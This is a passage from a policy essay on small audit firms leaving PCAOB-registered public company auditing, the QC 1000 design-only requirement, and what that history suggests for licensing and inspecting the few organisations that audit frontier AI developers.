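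Firms often complain that they can't find enough accountants, but PCAOB's *Data Points* shows little sign of a general shortage. Staff numbers at registered firms with issuer clients rose steadily, even relative to their clients' revenue. However, the number of certified public accountants grew only about half as fast as the number of other accountants. The totals also include staff who never work on public company audits, and most of those counted presumably work at the largest firms, so a regional office could still be short of people with the right experience.

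**Private equity and insurance.** An outside investor can make it harder for a firm to audit public companies, because auditors must be independent of their clients and an investor with many holdings creates more possible conflicts of interest. The investor may also prefer tax and consulting work, which grows faster and carries less legal risk. These reasons could explain an exit only at a firm that has such an investor or wants one. Insurance could matter at any firm, as it did in 2003, particularly if insurers charge extra for SEC work. The national figures on registrations and fines don't show which of these reasons mattered most at CliftonLarsonAllen or Armanino.

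### QC 1000

In May 2024 the PCAOB adopted QC 1000, which requires firms to identify risks to audit quality and design their quality control systems around those risks. The Board justified the standard partly by citing inspection results. Inspectors had found deficiencies in about 40 percent of the issuer audits they reviewed in 2022, up from 34 percent in 2021 and 29 percent in 2020, according to the SEC (2024).

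Every registered firm had to design a system that met the standard, as the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of QC 1000* (2024) sets out. Only firms with PCAOB work had to operate it. A firm with no such work would have had to write a full set of procedures for audits it was not doing. Accountants called this the "design-only" requirement.

Henry argued that it cost idle firms a good deal, brought little practical benefit and gave them a reason to surrender their registration. Her argument treats an idle registration as an option to take on a public client later. As a rough formula,

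**value of staying registered = chance of winning a public client × profit from that client − annual fee − expected cost of the quality control system**

Suppose a firm has a 10 percent chance each year of winning a public client worth $30,000 in total profit. Designing the system costs $15,000, which the firm spreads over five years if it must design one in advance. These figures are invented, except for the fee.

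| Rule | Expected profit a year | Fee | Expected system cost a year | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No QC 1000 | $3,000 | $500 | $0 | +$2,500 |
| Design a system now | $3,000 | $500 | $3,000 | −$500 |
| Design a system on winning a client | $3,000 | $500 | $1,500 | +$1,000 |

The firm leaves if it has to design the system now, but stays if it can wait until it has a client.

There is some evidence that real firms reasoned this way. In June 2026 a Board member said in PCAOB's *Statement on Proposed Amendments Related to QC 1000* that the number of design-only firms had been falling, particularly in 2025, and that some of the withdrawals were due to QC 1000. The standard was not yet in force, so these firms would have been leaving to avoid a future cost, as some firms did in 2003.

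The cost was probably modest for many of them. The Board member cites an estimate that about 70 of the American design-only firms (26 percent) did not already have to follow the US accounting profession's own quality management standard. The other 200 or so had a system they could adapt, but they would still have had to work out where the PCAOB's requirements differed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
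| 13 May 2024 | The PCAOB adopts QC 1000 |
| 9 September 2024 | The SEC approves it |
| September 2025 | The SEC publishes a one-year delay, from 15 December 2025 to 15 December 2026 |
| 9 June 2026 | The PCAOB proposes amendments |
| 9 September 2026 | The PCAOB adopts the amendments |
| 2 November 2026 | The SEC approves the amendments |
| 15 December 2026 | QC 1000 takes effect |

The September 2026 amendments removed the design-only requirement, so QC 1000 will apply only to firms with duties under PCAOB standards on actual engagements. The Board said it wanted to bring the standard closer to other quality management standards and reduce costs without weakening investor protection (PCAOB, 2026). The SEC gave the amendments final approval (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

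Henry also wanted the Board to drop a requirement for someone outside the firm to help oversee its quality control. She said that qualified people were hard to find and that the requirement would reduce the supply of auditors. But a speaker quoted in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* said that the Board's analysis made no obvious case for removing it, especially at firms with more than 500 issuer clients. The article also notes that the requirement did not apply to smaller firms, so the design-only rule is a much better example of a requirement that could have pushed them out.

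### Are investors safer with more small auditors?

The Board member who spoke about QC 1000 argued that investors in small companies need a larger supply of "responsible registered firms able to compete for business". The member's reason was that these companies can afford only small auditors, and larger auditors may not want them as clients. Mark Calabria, an economist on the Board, argued in the PCAOB's *Advancing Audit Quality Through Balanced Regulation* that large firms have the staff to absorb new requirements and small firms often do not. He said he would regularly consider how the Board's decisions affect concentration. Ho made a similar argument in 2025 and warned that expensive audits might discourage companies from going public.

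Williams's study gives this view some support. It linked potential competition to better audits and lower fees, and the potential competitors included registered firms with no public clients. The design-only rule was likely to drive those firms away.

However, small firms still have the highest deficiency rates. Investors gain nothing from a wider choice of auditors if the company picks a bad one. BF Borgers found clients easily, and the new entrants that Kitto and colleagues studied did worse audits than other firms.

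The Board member acknowledged that idle firms might be less prepared for public work without the design-only rule, and was interested in an alternative that would require a firm to design its system shortly before seeking a client. This looks better than either extreme. A manual written five years earlier is weak evidence that a firm is ready to audit a public company, but some preparation before the first audit would at least address the problem that Kitto and colleagues found. The Board member also proposed that inspectors train inexperienced firms, partly so that some would realise they were not ready.

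Ho questioned how much deficiency rates mean. Inspection reports don't rate the severity of each deficiency, so readers can't easily tell a serious failure from a disagreement over professional judgment. This is a fair criticism of comparisons between firms with similar rates, but a weaker defence of a firm like BF Borgers, which had skipped some of the most basic work.

In October 2026 the PCAOB's staff reported that inspection results had continued to improve across a broad range of firms inspected in 2025 (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). The reports on the six largest firms also showed better results (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*).

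The overall deficiency rate can fall without any firm improving, though, if inspectors review fewer small-firm audits. Suppose they review 200 large-firm audits, of which 10 percent are deficient, and 100 small-firm audits, of which 60 percent are. The overall rate is 27 percent. If they review only 50 small-firm audits the next year, it falls to 20 percent even if audit quality stays the same. The small-firm rate avoids this problem, but it can also fall because a very weak firm has closed or inspectors have become more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog asks whether the SEC or the new Board is diluting findings, although it focuses on the largest and most politically influential firms.

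### Inspecting the system behind the audits

PCAOB inspectors currently choose a sample of a firm's audits, look for deficiencies and infer from them how well the firm's quality control system works. Demetrios Logothetis, who became the Board's chairman in February 2026, proposed reversing this order in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*. Inspectors would mainly examine the system itself and use individual audits to check whether it works in practice.

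Logothetis denied that this was a plan to review fewer audits. He said that inspectors would keep a baseline of traditional file reviews and might look at more files in some cases. In April, he had told an advisory group that inspectors should use a firm's internal assessments to find its risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). A new Inspections Modernization Council of outside experts met in July and August to discuss the redesign.

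Logothetis argues that audit failures usually come from the way a firm works. One of his examples is Marcum, which regulators accused of taking on clients faster than it could handle them. Around 2003, as Marcum & Kliegman, it had taken on clients from departing firms. BF Borgers also supports his argument, because inspectors' most revealing observations there concerned workloads and sign-offs across the whole firm.

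The plan makes less sense for the smallest auditors. If a firm has only one public client, inspecting that audit covers all of its public company work, so inspectors have no other audits to draw conclusions about. The firm's quality control system may be just one partner and a purchased manual. Tidy paperwork could then hide poor audits, as it could under the old peer reviews. Relying on a firm's own view of its risks would also work badly if the firm were dishonest.

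A shift towards systems could also leave investors with less information, because the 12-month secrecy rule covers criticisms of a firm's quality control. Logothetis said that he did not intend to move findings into less visible parts of the reports, and that the Board could describe failures in individual audits more clearly without disclosing restricted material. But the Board can't publish the restricted criticisms early, however much time its inspectors spend on them. A company choosing a small auditor may still see only the findings about individual audits before it decides.

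## What does the episode suggest for inspecting the few organisations that evaluate AI systems?

Several researchers want a regulator like the PCAOB to oversee the organisations that test the most capable AI systems. Those organisations are about to get much more work. An Illinois law requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, and six companies have each promised the White House to hire one by 31 December 2026.

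The history of small audit firms gives some support for inspecting AI evaluators, particularly new ones. It is a poor guide to how much harm would result if evaluators left, because hundreds of similar firms remained after the small auditors left, while only a handful of organisations do some kinds of AI testing. Nobody appears to have studied how AI evaluators respond to inspection, so any lesson from the audit market is an inference.

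### Who evaluates frontier AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. An evaluation measures something about such a system, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The paper uses "audit" to mean a check of a developer's safety claims and practices against standards, based on non-public information.

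A paper estimated in January 2026 that probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Among private evaluators, METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. People from both organisations are among the paper's co-authors. Eight organisations, including METR, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. Many evaluators specialise. Apollo tests mainly for deception, SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Transluce examines the inner workings of models.

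The field has probably grown since then. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic then arranged with Accenture, a large consulting firm, to set up an evaluation practice.

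The wider market for checking AI is much bigger. A 2024 British government study counted 524 firms selling AI assurance, 84 of them specialists, according to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026). But most of this work presumably concerns ordinary business systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An earlier survey cited in the same paper found that only 37 percent of self-identified practitioners had taken part in an audit.

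### Where the demand comes from

Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. Two other states already regulated large AI developers, but neither required an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois law covers developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins.

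Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law, including its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then publishes a redacted report. It pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

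The audit clause does not require auditors to be licensed or their work to be inspected. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety. A consultancy that subcontracts the technical work could probably qualify, so there may be enough auditors to satisfy the law even if specialists stay away. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) reports the objection that the statute describes "a profession that does not exist".

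The other source of demand is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six companies made with the White House in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). As of 6 December, they had no deadline for completing the audits. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, so some may hire an auditor a month before those standards are ready to be audited against.

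Other states and members of Congress have focused on approving the evaluators, which many of the measures call "independent verification organisations". The table follows Kalkar and colleagues, except for the details of the Illinois clause.

| Measure | Status | Effect on evaluators and developers |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Developers need an annual audit from 2028, but the audit clause creates no licence for auditors |
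| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | The state approves evaluators, but developers need not use them |
| California AB 1405 | Companion to SB 813 | AI auditors must register by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | The state may select up to five evaluators for a pilot |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Evaluators could obtain a voluntary licence |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | A federal centre would license evaluators of frontier models |
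| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | Developers would need an assessment every six months by a federally licensed evaluator |

Illinois requires developers to be audited but does not approve the auditors. California approves evaluators, but nobody has to hire one. The FRONTIER AI Act would require audits and have the auditors approved, and it would require twice as many assessments of each developer per year as Illinois does.

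### Proposals to inspect the evaluators

The idea of copying the PCAOB is older than these laws. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) proposed a board that would set standards for AI audits and monitor the auditors. The board could discipline auditors, make developers change auditor periodically and stop auditors from selling other services to the same client. A regulator might also choose the auditor or pay it from a central fund.

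Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", similar to the PCAOB. It would set standards, accredit evaluators, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. They warn that requiring more audits than evaluators can do encourages them to cut corners. They want governments to monitor the supply of auditors and to consider training programmes or help for new entrants if too few firms control the market. Academic researchers could train as auditors, and people without accreditation could still do limited technical work.

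Kalkar and colleagues want a public or independent body to approve evaluators and check that they keep meeting the requirements. They expect evaluators to range from established firms to individual consultants, so they set out minimum obligations that all could meet. They also warn that legislation is moving faster than the design of the institutions it needs.

The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers pick their own auditors creates a conflict of interest, and proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. Insurers would then lose their own money if they judged the risks badly. This might reduce the need for an inspector, but insurance was one of the reasons small firms gave for leaving public company auditing, so an insurance requirement would not necessarily prevent exits.

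### Why exits could do more harm

Most companies that left a small auditor in 2003 and 2004 could hire another small firm that did the same kind of work. AI evaluators are harder to replace because they have different specialities. If there are ten evaluators, two in each of five specialities, and three leave at random, the chance that some speciality loses both its evaluators is one in three. The chance is higher if they leave for a shared reason, such as insurers refusing to cover tests for biological risks.

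The gap might not last, since staff could move to another evaluator and the new laws will presumably attract entrants. But the firms that entered public company auditing after 2004 did worse audits than established firms, even though their accountants could train in a licensed profession. New AI evaluators would have much less established training to draw on.

An evaluator can also stop auditing developers without closing. Much AI research uses products that anyone can buy, so a small nonprofit could give up confidential audits and keep publishing. A count of active organisations would not show such exits, just as the PCAOB's register did not show most of the first wave.

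The fixed costs of inspection pushed out audit firms with few public clients, and they would be a heavy burden on small evaluators too. If complying with inspection took two full-time people (an invented figure), that would be about 11 percent of the staff of an 18-person nonprofit, but only 0.2 percent of the staff of a 1,000-person consultancy. A consultancy with only one AI developer as a client might still decide that the work isn't worth it, as CliftonLarsonAllen may have decided about public companies. A nonprofit that earns little from its audits may stay for the sake of its mission, but only while donors cover the cost.

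Having few developers is less of a problem for funding the inspector itself. The Cato Institute reports that the PCAOB can levy fees on more than 8,400 public companies. An inspectorate costing $10 million a year would cost each of them about $1,200 on average, compared with $1.7 million for each of the six companies in the accord. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the Illinois threshold, $1.7 million is about a third of one percent of revenue.

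The number of developers matters more for evaluators' independence. Brundage and colleagues note that rules elsewhere typically treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides 10 or 15 percent of its fees, and that AI auditors may find those limits hard to meet. An evaluator that worked for all six signatories and nobody else would get an average of 16.7 percent of its fees from each, which is above both limits.

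### What an inspector could judge

A PCAOB inspector can call an audit deficient because auditing standards describe the evidence an auditor needs to support an opinion. The Illinois bill would require auditors of AI systems to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI audits. An early standard from the AI Evaluator Forum covers, among other things, conflicts of interest, the scope of an evaluation and limits on access. An inspector could check whether an evaluator had disclosed these, but would find it much harder to judge whether the tests were good enough.

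*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI components work together, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that over 66 percent were only concepts or proposals. Under these conditions, strict inspection could reward tidy paperwork, as peer review of accounting firms did.

The problem is smaller for audits of whether a developer follows its published safety plan, which *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes. The plan provides a standard, so an inspector could reread the evidence and check whether it supports the auditor's conclusion. This suggests inspecting compliance audits first and judging tests of dangerous capabilities more cautiously until evaluators agree on methods.

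Compliance alone is a limited goal, though. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic had committed to outside reviews about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A developer with a vague plan could easily pass such a review.

An inspector would also have to work out who was responsible for a weak evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often only days. An evaluator that ran too few tests may have been careless, or the developer may have given it only five days. In the second case, withdrawing the evaluator's accreditation would punish the wrong party. So the inspector would need records from developers too, and evaluators should refuse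 to give a clean conclusion when they lack the access to support one.

Finally, ten evaluators are too few for a statistical study of whether the weak ones leave. Researchers had more than 600 departing audit firms to study and still disagree about how much worse those firms were than the ones that stayed. An AI regulator would have to examine each exit individually.

### Design choices and their costs

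Scaling inspection to size would reduce the burden on small evaluators, but the PCAOB's cut-off of 100 clients would not suit them. No frontier evaluator audits nearly that many developers, so all of them would fall into the three-year cycle for smaller firms. Developers may release several generations of models in that time. A better rule might adjust the paperwork to the evaluator's size and the frequency of inspection to the danger of the systems it tests. Small evaluators that test the most dangerous systems would still face frequent inspections, and some might need help to pay for them.

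Public money or a levy on developers could provide that help. Brundage and colleagues list a levy, a fund run by a regulator and payment by insurers among the alternatives to developers paying their auditors directly, but recommend more research before choosing. None of these would fully protect an inspector from politics. The PCAOB's inspection budget fell by nearly 10 percent in 2026 and its entire board changed in January, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Needs Structural Reform, Insulation From Politics* (2026). A levy on six companies would also give each one influence as a payer. Brundage and colleagues suggest using several funding sources and letting more than one government appoint board members.

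Phased registration is partly under way, because California's deadline for AI auditors is 2029. The audit episode suggests an order for the phases. Uncertainty about how strict inspectors would be may have scared off some decent firms in 2003, so a regulator could publish its inspection criteria and run trial inspections before evaluators have to commit. It could also require a full quality control system only when an evaluator is about to take on a developer, which would avoid the mistake the PCAOB made with QC 1000. The drawback of phasing is that weak evaluators could sign reports for a year or two before anyone checked them.

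The record of new audit firms suggests that an inspector should review a new AI evaluator's first audit before the developer publishes it. This goes further than the accreditation programme that Brundage and colleagues propose, which would have a basic tier and extra endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. Reviewing first audits would delay some of them when evaluators are already scarce, and it would need skilled inspectors, who would probably come from the same few hundred people.

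Tracking exits is the cheapest of these measures. Brundage and colleagues want public reports at least every quarter on how much audit capacity exists and how fast it is growing. Those reports would be more useful if they also covered departures, which the proposal does not specifically mention. The regulator could require an evaluator that stops auditing to give notice, explain why and say who is taking over each client. Nobody collected this information about the small audit firms. But evaluators may not give their real reasons, and confidential contracts would limit what the regulator could publish.

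Collecting evaluators' records before inspections begin would also help. DeFond and Lennox could study firms that left early only because some had been through peer review. A state that introduces inspection and new liability rules in different years would also have a better chance of learning which one made evaluators leave.

### The case for strict inspection despite exits

The firms that left public company auditing had worse records with reviewers and inspectors than those that stayed, so a regulator should not treat every exit as a failure. Forecasts of exits were also badly wrong in 2003. AI evaluators who warn that inspection will drive them out may be overestimating the danger too, or may prefer not to be inspected.

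A careless evaluator can also be worse than none, because customers and insurers may rely on its report and make fewer checks of their own. The Illinois bill concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a false assurance could do far more harm than a bad audit of a small company. Because there are so few evaluators, one might also repeat the same mistake at several developers.

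The difficult case is a weak evaluator with no good replacement. Suppose a specialist finds 40 percent of the serious faults in the systems it tests. If it leaves and a specialist that finds 70 percent takes over, the exit helps. If a general consultancy that finds 20 percent takes over, the exit does harm, even though the inspector was right about the specialist. (These figures are invented.)

A regulator can inspect strictly without immediately removing every weak firm. Canada's audit regulator told BF Borgers to stop taking new clients before removing it. An AI regulator could do the same with an evaluator that is weak but hard to replace, and pay another evaluator to repeat its most important tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest repeating audits as a way to inspect them. Repeating audits would be expensive, but there are so few developers that the regulator could start with one or two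 a year. It would still need the power to remove a dishonest evaluator quickly, which the PCAOB lacked with BF Borgers.
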